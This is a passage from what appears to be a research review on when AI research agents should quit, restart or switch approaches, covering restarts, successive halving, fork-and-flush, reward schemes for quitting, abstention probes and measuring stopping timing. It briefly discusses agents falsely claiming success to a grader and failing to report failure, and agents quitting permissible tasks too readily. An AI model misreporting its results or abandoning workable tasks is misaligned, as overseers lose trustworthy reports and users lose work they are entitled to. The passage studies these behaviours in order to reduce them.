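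An agent held to its direction for a set number of ticks or failures can repeat a bad test, as the persona agent did. It would be better to let the agent leave only after it has shown that its test can detect a known effect of similar size. A harness can check whether the agent did this and what the result was, without judging the idea. The harness could then set a strict limit on further failures, because each one would be real evidence.

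The decision should therefore be divided. Besides stalled jobs, the harness can handle spending limits and missing control tests. A reviewer that has not seen the agent's long reasoning can better judge whether a negative result follows from the evidence. It is harder to delegate the decision about whether the question is still worth the money, because models are poor judges of research proposals and Station's agents often proposed work that an expert found unimportant. For an expensive project, the owner should make that decision, or at least set the budget and state in advance what kind of negative result would end the project.

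## Can restarts and parallel runs replace the decision to quit?

An owner who cannot tell whether a run is failing can sometimes manage without knowing. The harness can end every run on a schedule and start again, or run several agents side by side and keep the best result. If the task has a reliable score, these methods can settle which run or approach to drop, but not whether the research question is still worth the money.

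### Why starting again can save time

Suppose a program solves a problem in one hour half the time and in 100 hours otherwise, depending on random choices it makes at the start. Letting it run to the end takes 50.5 hours on average. Restarting it every hour until it succeeds takes two attempts on average, or two hours.

If T is the time an uninterrupted run would take and t is the cut-off for restarting, then:

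expected total time = E[min(T, t)] / P(T ≤ t)

The numerator is the average time spent on one attempt, and the denominator is the chance that an attempt finishes. In the example, a ten-hour cut-off gives an average of 11 hours, but with a half-hour cut-off the program never finishes.

Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman proved in *Optimal Speedup of Las Vegas Algorithms* (1993) that restarting at one fixed cut-off is optimal if the distribution of running times is known. If it is unknown, they give a sequence of attempts with lengths 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. These first 15 attempts spend the same total time on each length, with eight attempts of length 1 and one of length 8. The sequence's average running time exceeds the best possible average by a factor that grows only with the logarithm of that best average.

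Restarts help only when some runs are much slower than others and a slow run gives no sign that it is about to finish. If a run's chance of finishing in the next hour is the same however long it has been going, restarting makes no difference, and if the run makes steady progress, restarting throws that progress away.

The theory also assumes that the problem has a solution the program can find. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it does not. After one uninterrupted run has failed for six hours, the chance that the problem is solvable is still 82%, because the run may just be slow. After six failed one-hour attempts, it is only 12%. Restarts therefore give the owner better evidence for ending the project, if the attempts are independent. Attempts by agents built on the same model may not be, since the agents can all overlook the same idea.

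### Restarting a language-model agent

For an agent, a restart also removes the record of earlier mistakes from its history. *Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents* (2026) compared agents that resumed after an early failure with agents that started over. In one set of tests, those that started over completed 58 of 60 goals correctly, while those that resumed completed 47. On the study's main model, restarting also used 22% less energy per success, even though it repeated work.

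*Why Retrying Fails* (2026) explains such results with a simple model. An attempt succeeds with probability p₀ if the history is clean and with a lower probability p₁ if it contains a failed attempt. With K attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p₀)ᴷ if the harness clears the history between attempts, and 1 − (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)ᴷ⁻¹ if it does not. For SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, the paper gives p₀ as 0.761 and p₁ as 0.113. The model then predicts that at least one of three attempts will succeed 99% of the time if the history is cleared and 81% of the time if it is not.

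The model probably exaggerates the benefit because it treats the attempts as independent. If an agent can always solve 76% of the tasks and never the rest, clean retries add nothing. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) similarly argues that if a small model always chooses the same action in the same context, deleting a failed step makes it repeat the failure. A restart needs some source of variation, such as randomness in the model's output.

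Clearing the agent's history also discards what it learned. *AgentRewind* (2026) tested a compromise, using GPT-5.4 and a smaller version of that model: the agent started over but kept lessons from its failures. Agents that did this succeeded more often than agents that continued, and agents that were rewound to an earlier state succeeded more often still.

### Successive halving

A restart at a fixed time ignores how well the run was going. If runs can be scored before they finish, the harness can run several ideas and give more time to those with better scores. Successive halving is a standard method for this. *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (Jamieson and Talwalkar, 2015) applies it to choosing hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate that people fix before training a model.

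Suppose there are 16 ideas, and a full test of one takes 16 units of computing.

| Round | Ideas tested | Units for each | Units in the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1 | 16 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| 5 | 1 | 16 | 16 |

After each round, the harness drops the worse half of the ideas. The total is 80 units, compared with 256 for testing every idea in full. It falls to 48 if the surviving ideas can continue from where they stopped instead of restarting each test.

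The harness is most likely to wrongly drop ideas that start slowly. Suppose 15 of the 16 ideas score 70 after one unit and never improve, while the other scores 60 at first and gains 5 points each time its allowance doubles. That idea would reach 80 in a full test, but the harness drops it in the first round. Agents make the same mistake when they reject an untuned new approach after one short run.

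Jamieson and Talwalkar prove that successive halving finds the best candidate if the budget is large enough. Two candidates can be safely compared once each one's current score is within half the gap between their final scores of its own final value. But nobody knows in advance how quickly the scores will settle, so an early score can't rule out a candidate for certain. In their experiments, the method typically reached accuracy comparable to that of standard methods about ten times as fast.

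How well successive halving works depends on whether early rankings last. *LCDB 1.1* (2025) tested this with a database of learning curves, which plot a method's performance as it gets more training data. Successive halving almost always picked the best or second-best method when the curves rarely crossed, but did so less often when they crossed frequently.

One remedy is to predict how each learning curve will continue, but this may use more computing than it saves. Lin, Mayoraz and colleagues (2025) tested it on neural networks that predict clicks on advertisements, in *Successive Halving with Learning Curve Prediction via Latent Kronecker Gaussian Processes*. The predictor needed some fully trained networks to learn from, and using the same computing to keep more candidates worked better. Plain successive halving kept the best candidate in all 100 trials when at least 32 of the 256 candidates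 survived to the end.

*Hyperband* (2016) takes a different precaution by running several halving schedules, from strict to lenient. In most of its experiments, the strictest schedule alone would have done better, but nobody could have known that beforehand.

### Pruning runs by language models

Early scores can also guide the choice among runs in which a language model writes programs and an evaluator scores them. *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (Gupta, Lei and colleagues, 2026) measured how well a run's early rank predicted its final rank on 12 combinations of model and mathematical problem. The correlation ranged from 0 to 0.47 a tenth of the way through and exceeded 0.70 in 11 of the 12 cases by the halfway point. A harness that drops runs after a tenth of their budget would therefore often choose which to keep almost at random.

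Gupta and colleagues used recorded runs to simulate several ways to divide the computing needed for five full runs. The best schedule started 12 runs with different search rules and cut them to five after a quarter of a run, two at the halfway point and one at three-quarters. Its average score was 85.75%, compared with 84.54% for five full runs with different rules and 84.35% for five full runs of a simple baseline.

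The average gain is modest and includes a loss on one problem. With Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the best schedule scored 52.4% on a geometry problem, while five full runs of the baseline scored 56.1%. Pruning is less useful when one good method is already available and its runs need their full length.

### FunSearch's periodic resets

FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, was an early use of resets with language models. It keeps several separate populations of programs, called islands (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023, *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*). The system gives the model two earlier programs from a single island, and the model tries to write a better one. The model has no conversation history, so an island gets stuck only because of the programs it contains.

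Every four hours, FunSearch deletes all the programs in the half of the islands with the lowest best scores. It then restarts each empty island with the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island. The rule doesn't check whether an island is still improving, so it can delete islands that are making progress and keep ones that are stuck.

FunSearch was used to look for large cap sets, which are collections of points with no three in a line. In eight dimensions, it found a set of 512 points, larger than any known before, but only four of 140 experiments reached that size. At that rate, it would take about 24 experiments to have an even chance of at least one success, so a single failure would be almost no evidence against the method. *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery* (2025), which tested its own implementation of FunSearch, concluded that long searches gained little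 and that many shorter ones were far more useful.

### Why separate runs get stuck in different places

The fullest test of restarts on research agents is of fork-and-flush, a Microsoft Research method that Cai and colleagues described in October 2026. They began with how much runs of the same agent can differ: on one programming-contest task, eight runs levelled off at scores between 68.3 and 100.0, and more compute did not close the gap.

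To see why, they had a language model describe the method behind each solution and judge which of two solutions was closer to a third. They then placed the solutions on a two-dimensional map that fitted these judgements. The map matched 85% of the judgements they had not used to make it, compared with 50% expected by chance.

Most runs stayed within one region of the map, which Cai and colleagues call an idea basin. Compacting the history did not move the agents out of their basins, and they kept refining their early ideas. The maps rely on a single model to measure similarity, and on a scheduling task the basins overlapped so much that the researchers drew no conclusions from them.

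### How fork-and-flush works

The harness starts four agents with empty workspaces and gives each about 6% of the total budget. The highest-scoring agent then continues alone as the leader. When the run has used a third of its budget, the harness copies the leader's files to four agents with no memory of the earlier conversation. After each has used another 6% of the budget, the best of the four takes over and the harness discards the rest. The harness repeats this copying and selection at two-thirds of the budget.

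About 54% of the budget therefore goes to branches that the harness throws away. In return, a new approach gets some time to develop before the harness compares it with the others. On a task with a $100 budget, each branch gets about $6 of model usage, a fairer trial than the five minutes in Karpathy's loop.

In one run on a task of packing shapes into a small rectangle, three of the four new branches stayed close to the leader's solution. The fourth moved to another basin with its first submission, a jump 43 times as long as the typical step in an uninterrupted run, or ten times as long on a map drawn by a second method. The run's final score was 93.9, compared with 84.6 for the median uninterrupted run.

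### What it gained

Cai and colleagues tested fork-and-flush on 13 tasks in optimisation, engineering, cryptanalysis and scientific inference. They rescaled the scores on each task so that the worst run scored 0 and the best scored 1. With equal total budgets, fork-and-flush averaged 0.78, compared with 0.47 for a single long run and 0.54 for the best of four independent runs, each with a quarter of the budget.

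They also separated the two parts of the method on 11 of the tasks. The last column is a count from their results for each task.

| Method | Four branches | Empty history | Average score | Tasks on which it beat a single run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single run | No | No | 0.45 | – |
| Flush only | No | Yes | 0.55 | 6 of 11 |
| Fork only | Yes | No | 0.57 | 10 of 11 |
| Fork-and-flush | Yes | Yes | 0.71 | 10 of 11 |

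Flushing the agent's history is risky with only one branch, because the run has to continue with whatever the fresh agent does. Flushing alone raised average performance but did worse than an uninterrupted run on five tasks. Smith's compression agent, which also had an empty history and only one branch, never left its first method. With four branches, the harness can ignore the fresh starts that fail.

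On one task, recovering the secrets in 200 instances of a cryptographic problem, fork-and-flush solved 144.6 instances on average, fewer than the 155.3 solved by a single run. Forking alone and flushing alone also did worse than the single run. This may be because progress on the task came from accumulated understanding and long computations, which an interruption sets back, but Cai and colleagues did not test that explanation.

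The budgets in this comparison favour fork-and-flush, because the researchers generally set each task's budget at the point where single runs levelled off, which is when a new start is most likely to help. With a much smaller budget, a single run might still be improving, and there would be less to spare for branches that are later discarded.

The gain also depends on how much runs differ. Cai and colleagues tested three open models on logic puzzles of varying size. A model's results varied most between runs when it did about half as well as a strong conventional solver, and hardly at all when the puzzles were very easy or hopeless for it. Repeating a hopeless task four times therefore uses four times the resources with little or no benefit.

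### Why the schedule is fixed

During development, Cai and colleagues tried forking only when the agent was stuck, but 15 of 25 runs used their whole budget without ever meeting the condition for a plateau.

They found three problems with limiting how much an agent can spend without progress. Some steps cost several times as much as others, so the same limit was too short for some runs and too long for others. Tiny improvements kept resetting the count, even when the agent was only refining a poor idea. And a waiting period long enough to keep random fluctuations from triggering a fork, such as 20% of the budget, delayed the first fork too long. A counter can ignore tiny gains, as CostAda's does, but someone then has to decide what counts as tiny for each task.

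Both fixed schedules tested, one fork at half the budget or two at a third and two-thirds, beat single runs on all six tasks, but neither schedule beat the other on every task. Some of these averages rest on only one or two runs, but they suggest that the exact timing of a fork matters less than forking at all.

In each mid-run round, two of the four branches were also told to choose a different approach, even if the result got worse at first. These branches won 46% of 178 rounds, compared with the 50% expected if the instruction had no effect. The agents may still have followed the instruction and tried newer ideas that needed more than 6% of the budget to catch up, in which case the harness would have discarded them before they did.

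Fork-and-flush can drop an approach without a decision from the agent, but it never ends the project before the budget runs out. The harness also never gave the agents the size of the budget.

### When there is no early score to compare

Successive halving, FunSearch and fork-and-flush all need a score that is available early and means the same thing for every branch. Cai and colleagues' tasks all had automatic graders. Romera-Paredes and colleagues say FunSearch works best with a fast evaluator and a score that registers small improvements, which excludes problems such as proving theorems.

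Agents can already choose experiments well under such conditions. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), models and human experts directed experiments on eight AI research tasks while the same coding agent did the programming. The best model, Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing as the experts to reach the same score. But Jaffe and Sherburn designed the tasks to give quick feedback and be easy to check.

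In open-ended research, each branch may set its own test. In one case from Kanke's experiments, four agents or teams tested the same hypothesis about errors in language models. Three had said in advance that a difference of 5 percentage points would count as success, and they passed. The fourth had chosen 8 points and failed, although all three reviewers read all four results as support for the hypothesis. A harness that kept only passing branches would have dropped the fourth for setting a stricter test.

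Another model could judge the branches instead, but today's models are weak judges of research. In *TASTE*, Fable 5 agreed with researchers 60% of the time. A judge that picked the better of two branches at that rate would choose the best of four in a knockout 36% of the time, compared with 25% for a random choice. Whichever branch it chose, the harness would discard the other three.

Noisy scores cause a further problem because the run with the best score is likely to have benefited from luck. If four equally good branches have normally distributed scores, the winner's score will on average be about one standard deviation too high. The harness should therefore retest the winner on fresh data before reporting an improvement.

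Restarting itself does not require a score. The agents in the shadow evaluations could have started subagents with no record of their earlier failures but rarely did, and a harness could start them on a schedule instead. The owner would receive several independent attempts at the question. If their conclusions conflicted, someone would have to read each attempt and examine the tests behind it, which takes far longer than comparing two scores.

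## How could an agent be trained to quit at the right time?

Fixed rules and restarts work around an agent's poor judgement about when to quit. Training might improve the judgement itself, but a model learns to quit only if quitting can receive a higher reward than carrying on.

### Rewards that make quitting pay

Suppose an agent trained by reinforcement learning earns 1 for success and 0 for either failing or quitting. Continuing then has a higher expected reward than quitting as long as any chance of success remains. An agent with a one-in-a-thousand chance and a week of computing left should use the whole week if it has to, because the reward doesn't depend on how much computing it uses.

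Suppose quitting earns a reward r. An agent that would otherwise continue to the end of the project should quit when its chance of eventual success falls below r. In the running example from the theory of stopping, 40% of approaches are workable, and each experiment on a workable one succeeds 20% of the time. The table shows what happens if the agent compares its chance of eventual success with r after every failure.

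| Reward for quitting | Failures before the agent quits | Workable approaches it drops |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.25 | 4 | 41% |
| 0.05 | 12 | 7% |

When r is 0.5, the agent collects its reward without running an experiment, while at 0.05 it finds almost every workable approach but runs twelve experiments on each hopeless one. The right r depends on how much the outside option is worth compared with a success. That differs between projects, so a fixed r will be too high for some and too low for others.

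The agent may also be able to claim a success it did not achieve. Suppose the grader believes 30% of false claims and gives them the full reward of 1. On a hopeless project, a false claim then earns 0.3 on average, so honest quitting is the better choice only if its reward, r, is above 0.3. But such a high r would also make agents drop every project with less than a 30% chance of success. Penalising the false claims that the grader catches works better. If the penalty is 1, a false claim earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, and even a small r makes honesty the better choice. The agents in Owen and Bye's test did not report their failure, and they had little to gain from doing so because only a better score counted as success.

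### What a prompt achieves without training

*Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) measured how well instructions alone can get a model to quit. It tested 12 models on 144 tasks in simulated applications, such as banking and smart locks, using requests that left out something important. In one task, a user asks the agent to send all their Bitcoin to the address in a note, but the note lists two addresses. Another model scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness.

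Permission to quit raised safety by 0.17 points on average. A stricter prompt listed situations in which the agent had to quit, such as when it could not rule out harm from any available action. That prompt raised safety by 0.40 points and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Bonagiri and colleagues conclude that agents have a "compulsion to act" that permission alone does not overcome. Training that rewards only finished tasks would produce such a habit, but the experiment did not test the cause.

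Models differed widely. Under the stricter prompt, Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the tasks, and its safety score rose from 1.01 to 2.22. Llama 3.1 8B never quit. GPT-4o became safer, but its helpfulness score fell by 0.31 points.

The tasks were designed to go wrong, so the experiment cannot show whether the same prompt would make agents abandon work they could have finished safely. The experiment also studied agents that quit because of risk or ambiguity, not because their work was failing.

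### Quitting partway through an answer

Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, give a theory for a model that can quit at any point while writing an answer. They add an abstention action to the tokens the model can produce, which ends the answer and earns a fixed reward r. A finished answer earns 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. The value of a partly written answer is the expected reward for finishing it, which here equals the chance that the answer will be correct. The model quits as soon as this value falls below r.

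Davidov and colleagues prove that, if the value is known exactly, this rule does at least as well as never quitting, and strictly better if the value can ever fall below r. It also does at least as well as deciding from the question alone. But it can do worse than deciding at a fixed later point if an answer that starts badly can recover.

For example, suppose r is 0.3 and the value after 50 tokens is 0.2. By token 100, the model will have found either a promising route with a value of 0.8 (a 25% chance) or a dead end with a value of 0. The rule quits at token 50 and earns 0.3. Waiting until token 100 and quitting only at a dead end would earn 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.425 on average. The difference of 0.125 is the expected recovery surplus, the amount by which the rule can fall short in the proof.

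The surplus is zero if the model cannot repair early errors. In research it often won't be zero, because an agent can run an experiment and still quit if the result is bad. If experiments carried no penalty and the agent could always collect the quitting reward r later, it should never quit while it had any chance of success. Training for research therefore needs a penalty for each experiment as well as a reward for quitting. With both, the basic stopping rule applies, and r is the outside option.

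Davidov and colleagues also prove that no other rule does better if the underlying model is optimal. But an optimal model would correctly answer every question whose answer fits within the length limit, so little follows from this result about models that make mistakes.

Nobody knows the exact value in practice, so Davidov and colleagues estimate it with a probe, a small network that reads the hidden states in the model's last layer. They had the model write many complete answers, labelled every position in each one by whether the final answer was correct, and trained the probe to predict that label. The software stops the model when the probe's estimate falls below a threshold, so the model does not have to change.

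They tested two small models on mathematics. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, Microsoft's Phi-3 got 16% right when it answered everything. With a threshold that made it abstain on 90% of the problems, it got 64% of the rest right. Simpler methods, which decided whether to abstain from the question alone or after a fixed number of tokens, reached at most 34%. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math rose from 43% to 91%, compared with 75% for the best simpler method. A probe trained on grade-school problems worked nearly as well on the competition problems as one trained on competition problems.

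Phi-3 gives far fewer correct answers when it abstains to raise its accuracy. Out of 1,000 problems, it gets about 160 right if it answers them all, but only 64 if it answers 100. If each abstention earns a reward of r, abstaining that often raises the total reward only when 900r + 64 > 160, or r is above about 0.11. The theory assumes the same r throughout, although, as Davidov and colleagues point out, a nearly solved problem can be worth finishing even at moderate confidence.

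### Learning which evidence matters

A model trained to predict outcomes may pick up signs that merely accompany failure, such as the length of the run. *CaRT* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2025) tries to prevent this with counterfactual pairs, which are nearly identical histories that call for opposite decisions.

In their main experiment, one model plays a doctor questioning a patient, and the model in training decides when the doctor has asked enough. A separate model attempts a diagnosis after each question, which gives every point in the conversation a success rate. Liu and colleagues looked for a question that raised this rate by at least 50% and labelled the point after it "terminate". They then replaced only that question with one that left the rate below 30%, and labelled the new version "continue". GPT-4o wrote a reason for each label. They fine-tuned a model with 3 billion parameters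 to give a reason and then decide.

The model trained on paired examples became more likely to stop just when the success rate jumped. A model trained on the same number of unpaired examples became more likely to stop as the conversation grew longer, whatever the patient had said. The model trained on paired examples also did better than a policy of always asking the same number of questions. Its advantage was smaller on skin conditions, which its training didn't cover, but the model trained on unpaired examples did worse than the fixed policy there.

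The pairs contributed most of the improvement. The written reasons helped in the main test, but when Liu and colleagues tested the models on 102 conversations from matched pairs, the model trained with reasons decided correctly only 66% of the time, compared with 85% for the model trained without them.

CaRT teaches a model to stop when it knows enough, which is different from giving up. In training, the correct label is "continue" whenever information is missing, so the model never sees a case where information is missing but further questions would be pointless. A version for research would need such cases. For example, two project logs could contain the same five failed experiments, but a control test detects a known effect in the first log and misses it in the second. An agent should lean towards quitting in the first case and redesign the test in the second.

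### Correcting an agent while it learns

*Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Gungordu et al., 2026) describes agents that answer questions by searching Wikipedia and are corrected during reinforcement learning when they stop too early or too late. A controller scores each search by how new the information is and how much it helps with the question. If the score stays low for several searches, the controller inserts the message "Stop searching". If the agent tries to answer while its searches are still useful and it gives the correct answer too little probability, the controller inserts a message to search once more. These messages become rarer during training and finally disappear, so the agent has to decide on its own when to stop.

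The trained agent adapted its number of searches to the difficulty of the question. It made fewer searches than an agent trained without this control on a set of general questions (1.6 instead of 2.0) and more on questions that combine several facts (2.4 instead of 1.8).

Xiong and colleagues also tested whether the agent stopped at a good point. When they forced it to search once more, its accuracy on the multi-fact questions fell from 40% to 38%. When they removed its last search, accuracy fell to 29%. On average, stopping one search earlier or later would not have helped. The stop and continue messages accounted for about 3 percentage points of its 41% average accuracy across seven benchmarks.

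The controller uses the correct answer to decide when to intervene, but the answer to an open research question isn't known. Xiong and colleagues also tried a version without the answer, and it still did better than Search-R1, an earlier model trained to search. That version measures whether a search changes the model's beliefs and reduces its uncertainty, though in research a misleading experiment can do both.

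### Rewarding a correct reason for giving up

A model that trains only on solvable problems never learns when to give up. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) therefore trained a 3-billion-parameter model on about 70% answerable and 30% unanswerable questions. One unanswerable question asks for x² + y without defining y. Apart from a point for correct formatting, the rewards were as follows.

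| Question | Correct answer | Wrong or invented answer | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Unanswerable | – | 0 | 0.3, or 1 if the model also identifies what is missing |

Penalizing the model for giving up on answerable questions kept it from overusing "I don't know". Without the penalty, it refused 36% of answerable questions, compared with 20% under the full scheme, and its accuracy on them was 46% instead of 57%. The model also needed unanswerable questions in its training. Without them, it answered 67.5% of answerable questions correctly but refused only 4% of unanswerable ones, compared with 68% under the full scheme. Learning to give up therefore lowered accuracy on answerable questions by about ten percentage points.

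The bonus for a correct reason also changes when a model should give up. Suppose a model answers half of all answerable questions correctly. If it can never identify what is missing, "I don't know" is the better choice only when the chance that the question is answerable is below 17%. If it can identify what is missing 80% of the time, the limit rises to 36%. A model that understands why a question has no answer can therefore give up sooner. The same scheme would suit research, where a report that something did not work is of little use without a reason. But failed research projects don't come with the reference explanations that Liang, Zhai and Kang had for every unanswerable question.

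### Quitting in longer agent runs

*StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trained small models to predict from a coding agent's three latest steps whether its run would fail. The training data were excerpts from finished attempts at about 5,000 software tasks, each labelled by whether the attempt eventually passed its tests. The harness ends a run when the predicted chance of failure reaches a threshold. The training does not change the agent itself.

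The predictions are only moderately accurate. When a failing run and a successful run had used similar resources so far, the monitor gave the failing one a higher risk score about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The threshold also transferred badly between benchmarks. With the same agent, it wrongly ended 1% of successful runs on one benchmark and 28% on another, although the monitor ranked runs almost equally well on both.

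Part of the reason may be that successful runs were longer on the second benchmark, which left more chances for a false alarm, and a single false alarm ends the run. If each check had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a good run would survive four checks 96% of the time but 200 checks only 13% of the time. A threshold that works for a short coding task could therefore end most good research projects.

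In *Bench2Robust*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to cope with unreliable tools in customer-service tasks. In some episodes, retrying the failed tool works. In others, the agent has to switch to a different tool, and in the rest nothing works, so the agent faces a small version of the choice between continuing, switching and quitting. With the usual set of tools, training raised the success rate from 20% to 26% when tools failed. But the researchers did not reward quitting in the impossible episodes, because such a reward could have encouraged the agent to stop too soon. They therefore do not treat the experiment as evidence that an agent can learn from rewards when to quit.

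### Why research is harder to train on

All these methods rely on short attempts and on a known answer or an automatic test, but research projects are much longer. *Long-MDR* (2026) describes reinforcement learning for agents that search for and combine information, with attempts substantially longer than in earlier work: up to 128,000 tokens of context and more than 75 tool calls each. Early in training, the agents made poor use of these compute-heavy attempts. *KLong* (2026) trains agents on tasks that exceed the model's context window and involve long-running experiments, but it aims to teach them to solve these tasks, not to recognise when to drop them.

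A project that lasts several days can involve thousands of actions, and reinforcement learning usually needs several attempts at each task. At $100 per attempt, one pass through 1,000 projects with eight attempts at each would cost $800,000.

It is also hard to tell from the final reward whether any single decision was right. If a run fails after 2,000 actions, the mistake may have been to choose the idea, to trust a weak test on the first day or to quit on the third. One remedy is to copy the agent's files and history at the moment of decision and let many copies continue. The reward for quitting is known, so the researchers only have to estimate the chance of success if the agent continues. But if that chance is about 10%, they need about 140 copies to estimate it to within five percentage points. At $100 a copy, labeling one decision would cost $14,000. Liu and colleagues could label every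 point in a conversation because their diagnostic model only had to read the text and name a disease.

Even these labels would apply only to the agent that produced them. Liang, Ma and colleagues warn that a failed run does not prove that a different continuation would have failed. Their monitor, trained on runs by GPT models, was also less accurate on runs by Claude. As models improve, some approaches that were hopeless for an older agent will become workable, so the labels will go out of date.

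### No training at the level of projects yet

No published work appears to train an agent to switch or quit at the level of a research project. The closest work consists of prompts, tests and datasets.

One of the prompts Du and Chung use for Meta Reflection has the agent's switching policy saved in its private notes for it to follow later. *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026) includes a test of the "courage to quit", in which an agent reads the logs of an unproductive attempt to tune a system and should recommend ending the attempt. The test is useful for detecting agents that quit too late, but an agent that always recommended quitting would pass it.

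*SciΠvot* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) probably has the most suitable data. It contains 248 cases in which a senior researcher overruled an agent's plan, drawn from 26 projects that agents ran for weeks or months. Each case includes the agent's plan, the researcher's plan and the project's record up to that point. In 47 cases, the agent had declared an idea a success or a failure too soon, and in 65 it had kept a hypothesis or search strategy that it should have changed in light of earlier results. In one project, a small language model scored zero on several groups of coding problems, and the agent planned to try a larger model. The researcher kept the small one, and a later audit found that the scoring program had never extracted the answers from the model's output.

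At medium reasoning effort, four of the five leading models that Sun and colleagues tested chose the agent's original plan more often than the corrected one. All five did worse with the project record than without it, perhaps because the record also contains the agent's mistaken assumptions. A model trained on full project histories might learn to accept such assumptions. The scores do not measure research judgement in general, because Sun and colleagues mainly kept cases where models' answers varied.

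They suggest that the pairs could be used for training, but did not try this. There are few pairs for that purpose, and nobody knows what the original plans would have achieved.

In *TraceML*, Yan, Sun and colleagues (2026) collected a much larger set of 4,465 histories of people working on machine-learning competitions. They also ran two agents, both based on the small model GPT-5.4 mini, on seven of the competitions.

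| | Edits that changed direction | Returns to an abandoned approach |
|---|---|---|
| People | 25% | 9% of possible cases, among the top competitors |
| Codex | 9% | One in all runs |
| MLEvolve | 58% | None |

Switching direction at the right frequency is not enough. People's scores tended to improve in the three steps after a change of direction, whereas MLEvolve's gains and losses cancelled out. A prompt based on human practice moved some of Codex's habits closer to people's and others further away.

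An agent could use these histories to learn when people switch, but not when they quit, because Yan and colleagues removed histories too short to show repeated work. Many of those presumably came from people who gave up early. The remaining histories include people's code and scores but may not include their reasons for switching.

### What the training data would need to contain

Useful training data would include failed projects with a known cause. Researchers could create them by building small tasks with planted answers, such as datasets in which an effect is present, absent or too weak to detect within the budget. They would know when quitting was right, and if each experiment took only seconds, they could let many copies of the agent continue using little compute. Nobody knows whether an agent would apply what it learned there to a project lasting a week. The probe for Phi-3 and Qwen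 transferred well from easy to hard mathematics, but CaRT's advantage shrank on an unfamiliar medical subject.

Training tasks should include good ideas whose first test fails. *Agon* (2026) argues that agents abandon an idea after one negative result because they have never experienced how often first attempts fail. Suppose an idea has a 50% chance of being right, and a correct test would show its effect 90% of the time. A failed test lowers the chance that the idea is right to 9%. But if half of all first implementations contain a bug that hides the effect, a failed test lowers it only to 35%. To learn how much a failed test should count, an agent needs training tasks in which bugs are about as common as in real research.

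The training data should also include a realistic proportion of hopeless projects. If there are none, the agent will hardly ever quit, just as the version of Abstain-R1 trained without unanswerable questions hardly ever abstained. If there are too many, it may learn to quit by habit. Each example should also include the remaining budget and the available alternatives, which determine the outside option. Some runs should continue past the point where the agent chose to quit, so that the data include what it would have missed.

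The training data should also include honest negative reports, which are scarce in the literature because researchers more often write up successes. A good negative report describes the tests, shows that they could have detected the effect, and limits its conclusions to what they support. Bad reports, such as the TabPFN agent's paper in Kirgis and colleagues' study, would also be useful if given a low reward.

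On tasks with planted answers, researchers could ask the agent for the probability that the idea works and reward it with 1 − (probability − truth)², where truth is 1 if the idea works and 0 if it does not. The agent then gets the highest average reward by reporting the probability it believes. A fixed reward for every negative report would instead encourage the agent to run one weak test and quit.

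This scheme also gives the agent a reason to use good tests. In the running example, an agent that runs no experiments should report 40% and expect a reward of 0.76. After four failures of a weak test, which detects a workable approach 5% of the time, it should report 35% and expect 0.77. After four failures of a test that detects one 20% of the time, it should report 21% and expect 0.83. On a real project the truth is unknown, so someone would still have to check whether the report's conclusions follow from its tests.

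## How can the timing of quitting be measured?

Anyone who trains an agent to quit, or chooses a stopping rule for it, needs to tell good timing from bad. This is hard because nobody sees what an abandoned approach would have found. Suppose an agent drops an approach on Tuesday and gets a good score with the next one. The score does not show whether the first approach would have done better by Friday, or whether the agent should have dropped it on Monday. The agent may also have quit at a bad time and been lucky with its second approach.

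To measure timing, researchers need runs that continue past the point where an agent or a rule would have ended them. The simplest way is to let every run finish, then work out where the agent or rule would have stopped it.

### Asking the agent at every turn

*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) tested five models by questioning them about their own recorded runs. Each agent first worked without a budget limit. Then, for every turn except the last, the same model saw the run up to that point and the resources used so far, and had to judge whether it could still succeed within a given budget. It either gave a lower and an upper bound on the resources it still needed or declared the task impossible. Because the questions came after the run, they could not influence it or add to the resources it used.

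The tasks were solving Sokoban (a puzzle in which a badly pushed box can get stuck for good), answering questions that require searching, repairing software in SWE-bench, and managing a simulated warehouse with limited money, time and storage.

The models were too optimistic on runs that eventually failed. After using 60% of the budget, they still judged success possible more than 70% of the time, and they became much more pessimistic only in the last fifth. Models that were better at a task were not much better at judging whether they would finish it (the correlation was about 0.35).

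Lin and colleagues then calculated what would have happened if the harness had ended each run at the first "impossible".

| Model | Failed runs ended early | Tokens saved on failed runs | Published false-abort rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 58% | 64% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56% | 56% | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55% | 50% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 46% | 39% | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 37% | 28% | 2.2% |

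They report that this rule would have lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

The false-abort rates in the last column understate the risk because they are calculated per answer instead of per run, and a single wrong "impossible" ends a run. The totals also seem to include answers from failed runs, where a false abort cannot happen. On Sokoban, for example, Qwen solved only about nine puzzles, in runs that averaged 11 turns, but its rate is based on 1,038 answers.

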